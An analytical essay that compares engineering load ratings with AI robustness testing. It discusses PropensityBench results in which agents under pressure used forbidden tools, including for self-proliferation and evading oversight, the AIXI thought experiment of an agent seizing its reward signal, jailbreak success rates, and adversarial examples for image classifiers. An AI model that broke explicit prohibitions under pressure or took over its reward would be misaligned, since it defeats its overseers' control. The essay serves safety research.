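# Safety margins for AI when an attacker chooses the load

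## What a load rating promises and what it assumes about the load

A load rating is a published statement of how much load a structure or piece of equipment withstands, and under what test. Lifting cables, floors and bridges all have them. Engineers set the rating by estimating both the heaviest load the item will meet and its strength, and keeping a gap between the two. A load can be anything that pushes a system towards failure, such as a weight on a hook, the blast of a bomb, noise in a digital image, or pressure on an AI system to misbehave.

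People now make similar claims about AI. A pressure rating is a claim that an AI keeps behaving as intended up to a stated level of pressure. But engineers developed ratings for loads from nature or ordinary use, while some of the pressure on an AI system comes from people who choose the load to make it fail. Whether a rating is still meaningful then depends on the assumptions about load used to set it. Those assumptions are easiest to see in the rating of a steel cable.

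### A cable and its number

In *Factors of safety*, Dr. Drang (2025), a pseudonymous engineer with a doctorate in structural reliability, gives the example of a 20,000-pound load on a one-inch wire rope that breaks at about 103,400 pounds. The factor of safety is strength divided by expected load, which is about 5.17 for this rope. The safety margin is the spare strength between the expected load and failure, or about 83,400 pounds. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains that a safety factor is a multiplier, while a safety margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft in flight. Aircraft engineers often state the spare strength as a percentage, which Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads* gives as the factor minus one, times 100. For the rope, that is about 417 percent.

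A rope's rated load is its breaking strength divided by the required design factor. A US workplace rule, as published by FindLaw, requires a design factor of at least five for the common sizes of running wire rope in hoisting gear. This rope's strength of 103,400 pounds, divided by five, gives a maximum permitted load of 20,680 pounds. The federal rule on slings, eCFR's *§ 1910.184 Slings*, likewise defines rated capacity as the maximum working load permitted by its provisions. It requires manufacturers to pull welded end attachments to twice their rated capacity before first use, in a nondestructive test that checks construction and workmanship rather than finding the breaking point.

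A load rating applies only under certain conditions. According to *Wire Rope Slings*, guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the rated load depends on the strength of the material, the design factor, the type of hitch, the angle of the sling and how sharply it bends around the load. Users must not knot the sling or jerk the load. They must pad sharp edges, and a qualified person must inspect the sling each day before use. These are reasonable requirements for a rigging crew, because the crew wants the lift to succeed.

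### Strength and load as two curves

Both numbers in the ratio, strength and load, vary. Ropes of the same make break at slightly different loads, and nobody knows the heaviest thing a crane will lift in its working life. Dr. Drang recounts that in the 1960s structural engineers began to describe each quantity with a curve showing how likely each value is. Failure happens when an unusually heavy load is put on an unusually weak specimen.

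If both curves are bell-shaped and the two quantities vary independently, the calculation is short. Write $R$ for strength (engineers say resistance) and $S$ for load, $\mu$ for an average and $\sigma$ for a spread, meaning a standard deviation. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. C. A. Cornell published it in 1969, according to *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024), teaching material from the University of British Columbia.

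Suppose strength averages 30 tons and load averages 15 tons, each with a spread of 3. The factor of safety is 2. The reliability index is the gap between the averages, 15, divided by the combined spread, about 4.24, which gives about 3.5. A table in Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) lists a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 for an index of 3.09 and 1 in 10,000 for an index of 3.71. The chance in this example falls between them, near 1 in 5,000, over whatever period the load curve describes.

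The factor of 2 is much less informative than this. If both averages stay the same but both spreads widen to 5, the index drops to 2.1, a failure chance of about 1 in 60. If instead the strength curve stays the same and the load's spread narrows to 1, as it might for a water tank with a fixed capacity, the chance falls to about one in a million. Chakraborty writes in *Introduction to Structural Reliability* that two structures with the same factor of safety can have different failure probabilities. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* goes further and says that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, except as a marker of where a whole distribution lies.

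Building codes adopted the idea. According to Dr. Drang, American engineers multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the less predictable weight of people and furniture by 1.6, then multiply the bending strength of steel by 0.90. The Eurocode, the European family of structural standards, gives target failure probabilities for different safety classes (Jonkman, Steenbergen and colleagues, *Probabilistic Design*, 2015).

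A figure like 1 in 5,000 needs some caution even when nobody is attacking anything. It comes from the far ends of the curves, where data are thinnest. Test results on a material often cannot distinguish between two plausible curve shapes, Hansson points out; the choice hardly matters in the middle and can matter enormously in the tails. And the curves represent only part of what a margin is for. In his summary of the standard accounts, safety factors compensate for

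- loads heavier than foreseen,
- material worse than foreseen,
- an imperfect theory of how the thing fails,
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about, and
- human error, for example in the design.

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* classes the load and material items as variability and the other three as genuine uncertainty. A probability curve can represent variability, but it is much harder to see how a calculation could allow for being the wrong calculation. The Tacoma Narrows bridge fell because engineers had missed a way the load could destroy it, and widening the curve for the loads they did consider would not have revealed it. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge what a safety measure achieves, while safety factors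 remain necessary for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

Raising the safety factor from 2 to 3 treats an attacker as a load heavier than foreseen. This works when the attacker can only add more of the same kind of load and somebody knows roughly how much more.

### When somebody chooses the load

The shortcut above works for bell curves. The general method takes each possible load, multiplies its likelihood by the chance that strength falls short of it, and adds up the results:

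$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int F_R(s)\, f_S(s)\, ds$$

Here $f_S(s)$ is the load curve and $F_R(s)$ is the chance that strength lies below $s$. If an attacker chooses the load, it is no longer a random draw from $f_S$, and the sum reduces to a single term, $F_R$ at the load the attacker brings. Suppose strength averages 30 tons with a spread of 3. An attacker who can manage only 15 tons succeeds about once in 3.5 million tries on different specimens. With 24 tons the chance is about 1 in 44, with 30 it is even, and with 36 the structure almost always fails. The 1 in 5,000 figure does not apply to any of these cases. The chance of failure now depends on how the structure's strength, which is slightly uncertain, compares with the load the attacker can bring. An attacker can also use a published rating to estimate roughly how much load to bring.

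Some engineers would object that this gives up on probability too quickly. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) defend probability as a way of reasoning rationally under uncertainty, against the objection they often hear that it has no place in security because human action is intentional and unpredictable. They study a motor controller that receives its sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote, so an attacker who can forge two channels controls the outcome. Instead of time to failure, they measure the attacker's effort in encryption keys tried, and they calculate the chance of success as a function of that effort. Giving each channel its own key can raise the required effort substantially, but it does not make up for a badly weakened cipher.

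So we can still give a probability, but it is conditional on the number of tries, and we don't know how many tries anyone will make. You could draw a curve for the number of tries too. Jonkman and colleagues distinguish probability as a long-run frequency from probability as a person's degree of belief. Decades of measurements can support a curve for wind, but a curve for attackers is mostly belief and can go out of date the day somebody publishes a new tool.

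In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham contrast accident with malice by describing two computers. Most engineers program Murphy's computer, which occasionally goes wrong by accident. Anderson and Needham worked on cryptographic protocols, in which machines exchange perhaps two to five messages to establish each other's identity. These protocols run on Satan's computer, a network controlled by an opponent, where answers can be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Protocols only a few lines long contained errors that specialists took twelve and seventeen years to notice. Random faults on the line would hardly ever have produced the exact messages needed to expose them.

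Against an opponent like that, four assumptions behind an ordinary rating fail, and they fail separately.

**A load rating assumes that nobody aims the load at the weakest point.** A steel beam can bend permanently, buckle sideways, crumple locally or tear at a bolt. Each of these failures has its own factor of safety, and ordinary use does not single out the lowest one. The federal rule for chain slings is cautious. If a hook or link is weaker than the chain, the weakest component's rating applies to the whole sling. This is also the right rule against an attacker, provided the designer has a complete list of components. Anderson and Needham show that the list is often incomplete. Surveys of banks and electricity meters found that the great majority of real security failures came from blunders in design and management, and that attackers rarely attacked the encryption algorithm directly.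 In one prepayment meter system, the designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code. However strong the cipher around the credit, someone could make a token priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and run a meter almost for ever.

**One number describes the load.** A rating of "up to 20,680 pounds" limits the weight and assumes that the user controls the other conditions that could break the sling. One of these is the angle of the legs. When a weight hangs from two vertical legs, each carries half of it. When the legs spread until each is 30 degrees from the horizontal, each carries the full weight, and at 10 degrees each carries almost three times the weight. The pull on each leg is then nearly six times what it was in the vertical case, enough to use up a safety factor of five, although the weight is the same. OSHA tells users to avoid angles below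 30 degrees unless the manufacturer recommends them. Someone who wants the sling to break can ignore that advice, and can also jerk the load, knot the sling or run it over a sharp edge.

**Layers fail independently.** Engineers often put several barriers in a row. Hansson describes Swedish plans to put nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 cases, all three fail together once in a million. Cuoq (2012), in *Security and safety*, argues that this multiplication is sound against a "harsh but neutral universe" but not against a clever attacker, because all the layers tend to fail in the same circumstances, when someone capable is trying to get through. His example is airport security, where a terrorist able to defeat the baggage checks can also work out the right answer on an immigration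 form that asks about plans to overthrow the government. If three layers all stop the same 99 attackers out of 100, the remaining attacker passes all three, and the failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in a million. Extra parts can even help an attacker. In the motor controller of Gashi and colleagues, another channel protects against accidental faults but gives an eavesdropper another place to listen.

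**A load rating assumes that past failures don't change future loads.** When a bridge falls, engineers study the wreck and change the code, and the collapse doesn't affect the wind on the next bridge. Attackers, however, learn from failures and share what they learn. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, without tying the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to other thieves, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. In satellite television, people recorded encrypted programmes and later decrypted them with a log that a paying subscriber had posted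 on the internet.

Sharing also makes it harder to measure how difficult an attack is. The "cost to break" a system, which security engineers also call the work factor, is the time, skill, equipment or money an attacker needs to succeed. The thief who discovered the card trick needed much more of these than the people he taught, though the bank's cards were no weaker when they learned it. Anyone who gives a single figure for the cost to break therefore has to state which attacker it applies to.

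Any rating against an opponent therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. Even a careful one leaves room for dispute. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published an authentication protocol that explicitly assumed an intruder on every communication path, able to copy, alter, replay and forge messages. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack in which a user, Alice, opens a conversation with a dishonest participant, who relays parts of it to Bob and impersonates Alice. Anderson and Needham compare it to playing two grandmasters at postal chess by forwarding each one's moves to the other, and they count it among the errors that took years to find. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, argues instead that the attack lies outside the stated model, because the 1978 paper offered its service to parties who choose to communicate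 securely and its intruder had no identity of his own on the network. Paulson seems right about what the paper claimed, but anyone who ran the protocol among participants they could not all trust was still exposed to the attack.

### Pressure on an AI system

Much of the pressure on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, comes from text that people have written. Safeguards are the measures that stop an AI from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, monitoring, and limiting access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the AI that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so once one person finds and shares it, many people can use it. Testers report results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least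 one attempt succeeded. These two figures can differ widely. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, without regard to the defence being tested, much as a manufacturer pulls every sling in the same straight line. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defence behaves and revises the attack in response.

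A cable that holds 20,000 pounds will hold 10,000 on the same hook, and this ordering gives "up to" its meaning in a rating. Text has no obvious equivalent of the pound. Researchers have built graded scales of pressure for language models, but a model that withstands the top of such a scale might still fail under something milder that the scale's designers never thought of. Makers of safes instead rate their products by the attacker's time, tools and skill. If a developer announces that its AI behaves as intended up to pressure level X, then X could work like the number on a sling for ordinary users. Against someone who picks the pressure, retries and shares what works, X would have to measure the attacker's resources and skill, within a stated threat model and based on adaptive tests. It is unclear whether anyone can measure X that way, and how long the figure would stay accurate once attackers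 have access to the system.

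## Language models tested under graded pressure

The closest thing AI has to a load test gives a language model a simulated job, blocks the permitted way of finishing it, and raises the pressure until the model breaks a rule or the test ends. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 this way. Its results are detailed enough to work out a rough pressure rating for each model, but they also show that the rating can drop sharply even when no one raises the pressure.

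### A broken tool and a forbidden one

Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could call tools (software functions) instead of only writing text. Every scenario offered two tools for finishing the task, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions named the forbidden tool, described the harm it would do and told the agent not to use it. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the agent that the fault lay in the system behind the tool, not in its request. The agent could keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. All the tools were simulated, so none could do real harm.

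The 979 scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI copying itself, acquiring resources or evading oversight. Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario under six types of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. Each type has five components, and the table shows one for each type.

| Type of pressure | Mildest message | Strongest message |
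|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline more than six months away | Less than an hour left |
| Financial | Revenue down 1–5% | Revenue down more than 95% |
| Resource deprivation | 95–99% of processing capacity left | Less than 1% left |
| Self-preservation | Rumours that another system may replace the agent | Replacement almost certain |
| Power-seeking | Influence over less than 5% of the organisation | Influence over nearly all of it |
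| Evaluation awareness | People review most of the agent's actions | People review only catastrophes |

At level 0 the agent receives only the task. Each of levels 1 to 12 adds a message that combines stronger versions of the components than the last, and the senders become more senior, from automated systems to executives and board members. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each level and can see the whole history. A run lasts at most 156 turns and ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

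The failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool at least once. The average across the twelve models rose from 18.6 percent at level 0 to 46.9 percent by level 12. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate, at 10.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0 percent. Ignorance of the rules does not explain the failures, because when the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99 percent of the answers were "no".

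### Reading off a rating

A rating depends on the failure rate people are willing to accept. If the limit is 10 percent, the rating is the highest level by which no more than 10 percent of runs have failed. Sehwag and colleagues don't publish ratings, but they give each model's overall failure rate and the share of its failures that had happened by each level. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the share of all runs that had failed by that level. For example, o3 failed in 10.5 percent of runs overall, and 54.6 percent of those failures had happened by level 1, so about 5.7 percent of its runs had failed by then. The figures for levels 1 and 4 below come from this calculation.

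| Model | Failed by level 0 | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 12 | Rating at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 15.8% | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 46.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 30.9% | 70.8% | 77.8% | 0 |
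| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 58.2% | 76.7% | 79.0% | none |

The five models the table omits also fail more than 10 percent of the time with no pressure, so they get no rating. With a limit of 5 percent, no model rates above level 0.

I would not put much weight on o3's rating of 8. Its estimated failure rate is 9.9 percent at level 8 and 10.1 percent at level 9, and its overall rate varied by about 0.6 percentage points between repeated evaluations, so a slightly different evaluation could have produced a rating of 5 or 12. The table is more useful for showing how little a model's behaviour without pressure predicts its behaviour under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 start with almost the same failure rate, but by level 4 one has failed about six times as often as the other.

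The choice of measure also affects which model looks safer. Sehwag and colleagues report a "resilience" score, the average level at which a model's failures occur. GPT-4o has the highest score, 5.8, compared with 2.5 for o3. But the score includes only the runs that failed, and GPT-4o failed more than four times as often as o3, so anyone who used resilience as a load rating would choose the wrong model.

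Another problem with the scale is that an agent that reaches level 8 has not only received more severe messages but also spent much longer facing a broken tool. Because the failure count is cumulative, it might well rise even if all twelve messages were equally mild. Separating the two effects would require running the same test with the mildest message repeated twelve times. On average, 58 percent of failures happened by level 1, so most of the scale's upper half adds little.

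A 10 percent limit is very lax compared with the earlier structural example, where the chance of failure was about 1 in 5,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails that rarely, a tester would need about 15,000 independent runs without a failure. PropensityBench has only 5,874 tasks, and they are not fully independent because groups of six share a scenario.

### Pressure over several rounds of conversation

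In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) applied pressure in conversation rather than during an agent's work. They started from ordinary questions, such as how to settle a workplace dispute fairly. Another language model rewrote each question to add two of five stressors: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. Each later round continued from the tested model's previous answer and added another stressor.

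Software scored every answer for toxic language, for matches with 24 patterns of unsafe advice, and for phrases of refusal. The robustness score is

$$\text{robustness} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (0.7 \times \text{unsafe advice} + 0.3 \times \text{toxicity}) + \text{refusal}\bigr)$$

Jamshidi and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, and report that robustness changes little under moderate pressure and then drops sharply. Answers that started above 0.7 mostly held up, while answers that started below 0.4 deteriorated quickly. The sharp drop, if real, matters a great deal for ratings, because a test at slightly lower pressure would give almost no warning of it.

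The evidence for it is poor. The paper doesn't state how many prompts or rounds the group used, and many of its tables contain algebraic symbols where the measurements should be. The reported measurements also conflict. One table gives LLaMA-3-8B the highest mean robustness, at 0.62 against 0.46 for GPT-4o, but another ranks it last for robustness after stress, at 0.54 against 0.93. The score also rises when a model refuses, even if it should have answered the question. I don't think anyone could derive a rating from these results.

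In this design, adding the same two stressors in a different order can produce a different prompt, so a scale that only counts stressors doesn't fully specify the load.

### The same pressure under chosen conditions

Sehwag and colleagues tested this kind of problem by changing the forbidden tool's name. In the main runs, the name signalled danger. In a second set, they gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and left its function, the prohibition and the warning about consequences unchanged. The average failure rate by level 12 rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent. The rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent for o4-mini and from 10.5 to 40.3 percent for o3.

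Under the harmless name, o3 fails in about 17 percent of runs with no pressure, so its rating at a 10 percent failure limit drops from 8 to no rating. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash fails in less than 10 percent of runs at level 0, and its failure rate reaches about 39 percent at level 1.

The failure rate also depends on the setting. With the alarming tool names, o4-mini failed in 4.3 percent of biosecurity runs and 31.3 percent of cybersecurity runs. An attacker could combine the worst setting with the harmless name and raise the rate to 72.4 percent. The same sort of choice raises Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 12.2 percent overall to 60.1 percent in the self-proliferation scenarios. Neither choice raises the pressure level, just as spreading a sling's legs adds no weight. A cautious developer could follow the rule for chain slings and publish only the rate for the worst combination, but that would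 cover only the combinations somebody had thought to test.

Sehwag and colleagues call PropensityBench a stress test and distinguish it from a jailbreak. Its messages don't respond to what the agent does, and the researchers suggest that responsive messages might expose more failures. Their threat model treats the agent as the possible source of harm and includes no outside attacker. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence about whether deadlines and budget cuts could lead an agent to misbehave, but it is only a static test of how the agent would respond to an attacker. It also doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because in most jobs the permitted tool usually functions.

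### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers test a model on thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur every day in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small samples.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities. A test that produced no harmful answers is therefore still informative, because some queries were more likely to produce one than others.

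Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest queries, it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast chance of harm is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000, 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000, and 1 in 15 for the riskiest in a million. The risk rises because people have asked the model more things, even though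 the model hasn't changed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of cases. Across their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

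The researchers also tested the method on requests that weren't harmful. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not.

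For ordinary use, this forecasting method is a real advance on counting failures. It assumes, though, that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. The method is a good way to estimate the far end of the load curve, but an attacker chooses queries deliberately rather than sampling them from that curve. The longest forecasts Jones and colleagues checked also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, well short of the billions that motivate the work.

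### Searching for the failure

Other researchers search for cases where a model behaves badly. Transluce, a research nonprofit, trains language models as "investigator agents" to write prompts meant to elicit a specified behaviour from another model. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, one model holds long conversations with the model under test, in scenarios that can look quite ordinary. It simulates the users and tools and changes its approach as it goes, and another model grades the transcripts.

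Jones and colleagues point out that searches like these can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or settling for the best result nearby. The first problem matters when estimating how often ordinary users will run into trouble, but much less when assessing the risk from attackers. Even if users would stumble on a prompt only once in a trillion queries, a person who has found it can use it whenever they like.

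The second objection is stronger when there is an attacker. An unsuccessful search shows only that one searcher found nothing with one budget, and a more skilled searcher might find something.

Search is the only method here that approximates a load chosen by an attacker, because the searcher wants a failure and can revise each attempt based on the last. PropensityBench sends messages that its designers wrote beforehand. The Montréal group picks each new stressor without regard to whether the previous one worked. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of many loads, but nobody chose those loads to cause a failure. A search limited to ordinary-looking scenarios still leaves out strange inputs that an attacker could use.

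### Whether security thinking applies without an attacker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI designers need something close to security thinking even when no person is attacking. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), he contrasts a bridge engineer, who has to find one design that stays up, with a security engineer, who has to find a design that survives every attack the opponent can think of. For the security engineer, a long run of failed attacks is only evidence, not proof, that the next one will fail.

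According to Yudkowsky, a very capable AI creates the security engineer's problem on its own. It searches for the action that best serves its objective, and if the objective has a flaw that ordinary behaviour never reaches, a strong enough search may find it. His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximise the signal.

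The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Yudkowsky replies that it could earn far more reward by building machines that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, which suddenly makes data that looked random very easy to compress.

If he is right, a failure rate is the wrong thing to limit. He says that NASA would not accept a space probe whose software crashes when seven planets line up, however unlikely that is, because the crash reveals a design flaw. He also compares strengthening one part of a defence to building a taller gate in the middle of a desert, where the attacker walks around it. He would prefer to build an AI that isn't looking for a way around.

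The AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. According to a summary of Pope's post, training a system to predict things does not make it want to predict them, or want the world to be easier to predict. If this is right, Schmidhuber's AI may never seek out encrypted zeros.

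Pope also thinks that training shapes a model's values fairly directly. He argues that people came to love ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them, so developers can keep an AI from acquiring bad values by not rewarding bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. But he considers this an ordinary engineering problem and expects present alignment methods to keep working as models improve.

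A contributor to the online discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* adds that machine learning tolerates large changes. Researchers can double a model's size or swap one model for another, while doubling a rocket's fuel in flight would blow it up. I think this is the weakest part of the case. It shows that models keep working after changes that nobody selected to cause harm, which is also true of many systems that attackers break easily. Even a change as small as renaming one tool nearly quadrupled o4-mini's failure rate.

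Pope's point about wanting is stronger, because AIXI is a maximiser by definition and a trained language model may not be. The dispute is therefore largely about whether training produces systems that search hard for the extremes of some objective.

PropensityBench offers a little evidence for each side. Agents took a forbidden route with no attacker present, because the permitted one was blocked. But the designers had given them that route and described it, so no agent had to discover a loophole. If capability alone strained a model's safeguards, more capable models should have failed more often, but Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and failure. That result can't settle much, because the twelve models came from several companies and were all trained differently, and none was the superhuman optimiser that Yudkowsky has in mind.

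Pope's argument is about what training produces. It is much less reassuring when a person tries different wordings and settings until the model fails, because the comparison with computer security then holds even if the model isn't an optimiser.

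## Image classifiers under random and chosen noise

For image classifiers, researchers can calculate how much an attacker gains by choosing the load. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three for the colours of each pixel, and the load is a change to those numbers. Pressure on a language model has no natural unit, but a change to a picture does. Its size is the ordinary distance between the original and changed pictures, treated as points in a space with one dimension for each number. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

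### The nearest error of a linear classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the picture $x$ by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

It gives one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative, so the pictures that score zero form a flat boundary. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$. An attacker gets the most out of a change of a given length by pointing it straight at the boundary, along $w$. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

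$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the list of weights.

Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of the $d$ components of a random unit vector add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the square of its component along $w$ averages $1/d$. That component is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Noise of length $t$ moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by only about $t/\sqrt{d}$, so it must be about $r\sqrt{d}$ long to cover the distance $r$.

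For the 224 by 224 picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. If a chosen change of length 1 flips the label, random noise must have a length of about 388 to do the same. A tester who used only random noise would therefore overstate the classifier's strength against an attacker by a factor of about 388. The wire rope's safety factor of five is far too small to cover that error.

### Deep networks and attackers with partial control

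Modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose boundaries can curve. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the same relation roughly holds for these networks if the boundary between each pair of neighbouring labels is nearly flat. They also considered attackers who control only part of the load. If $m$ of the $d$ directions are picked at random and the attacker finds the best change within those, its length must be about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1 percent of the directions, the attacker needs a change only about 10 times as long as the shortest possible one. Even 10 directions out of 150,528 reduce the factor from 388 to about 123.

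To check the formula, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pictures for each of four networks and searched for the shortest harmful change, first in all directions and then within a random selection of directions. On average, the restricted changes were at most 10 percent longer than predicted. For VGG-19, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the difference was 4 percent when the attacker had one direction in 100. The published averages don't go below one direction in 100, so they don't directly test purely random noise. The researchers compared all three kinds of load on one photograph of a cauliflower. Random noise, noise with 10 chosen directions and a fully chosen change all made a network label it an artichoke, but the random noise was plainly visible.

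The weak point of the analysis is its assumption that the classifier's boundaries are flat. Their curvature is hard to compute in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several labels met. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other random loads, including rounding errors and noise that affects only a few pixels.

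### What an error rate under noise implies

A tester usually has an error rate rather than a distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed how to get from one to the other. Add bell-curve noise of spread $\sigma$ to every number in a picture, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. That part also follows a bell curve of spread $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. A copy fails when it exceeds the distance $r$, so $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$ standard deviations. Solving for the distance gives

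$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the error rate is 1 percent under noise with a spread of $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where each number in the picture runs from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about 39, which is 167 times that distance. The factor is smaller than 388 because this noise causes an error only in the one case in 100 where an unusually large part of it points toward the error. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.23 evenly over the picture, each number moves by about 0.15 of a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, while the random noise typically moves each by about 25 steps.

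The ratio $r/\sigma$ is the structural engineer's reliability index. The distance to the nearest error grows with the index, but slowly:

| Error rate under noise of spread 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |

Cutting errors under random noise by a factor of ten million moves the nearest error 2.6 times as far away. An attacker still needs a change with a length of only 0.60, while typical random noise has a length of 39. A classifier can therefore do very well under random noise and still fail on a small change chosen by an attacker.

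Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate, then used the network's gradients to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but the formula doesn't guarantee a minimum distance. One network mistook 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 away, but the search found one at 0.189 and a different wrong label at 0.024.

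Training on noisy pictures reduced random errors and moved the nearest errors farther from the original pictures. Adversarial training, in which developers search for attacks during training and teach the network to resist them, also did both, with a larger effect on the nearest errors. The two improvements do not always occur together. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small chosen changes better but did no better under noise. Training a network to resist one kind of change can also make it less accurate on another. On pictures with the most severe change in contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for an ordinary one.

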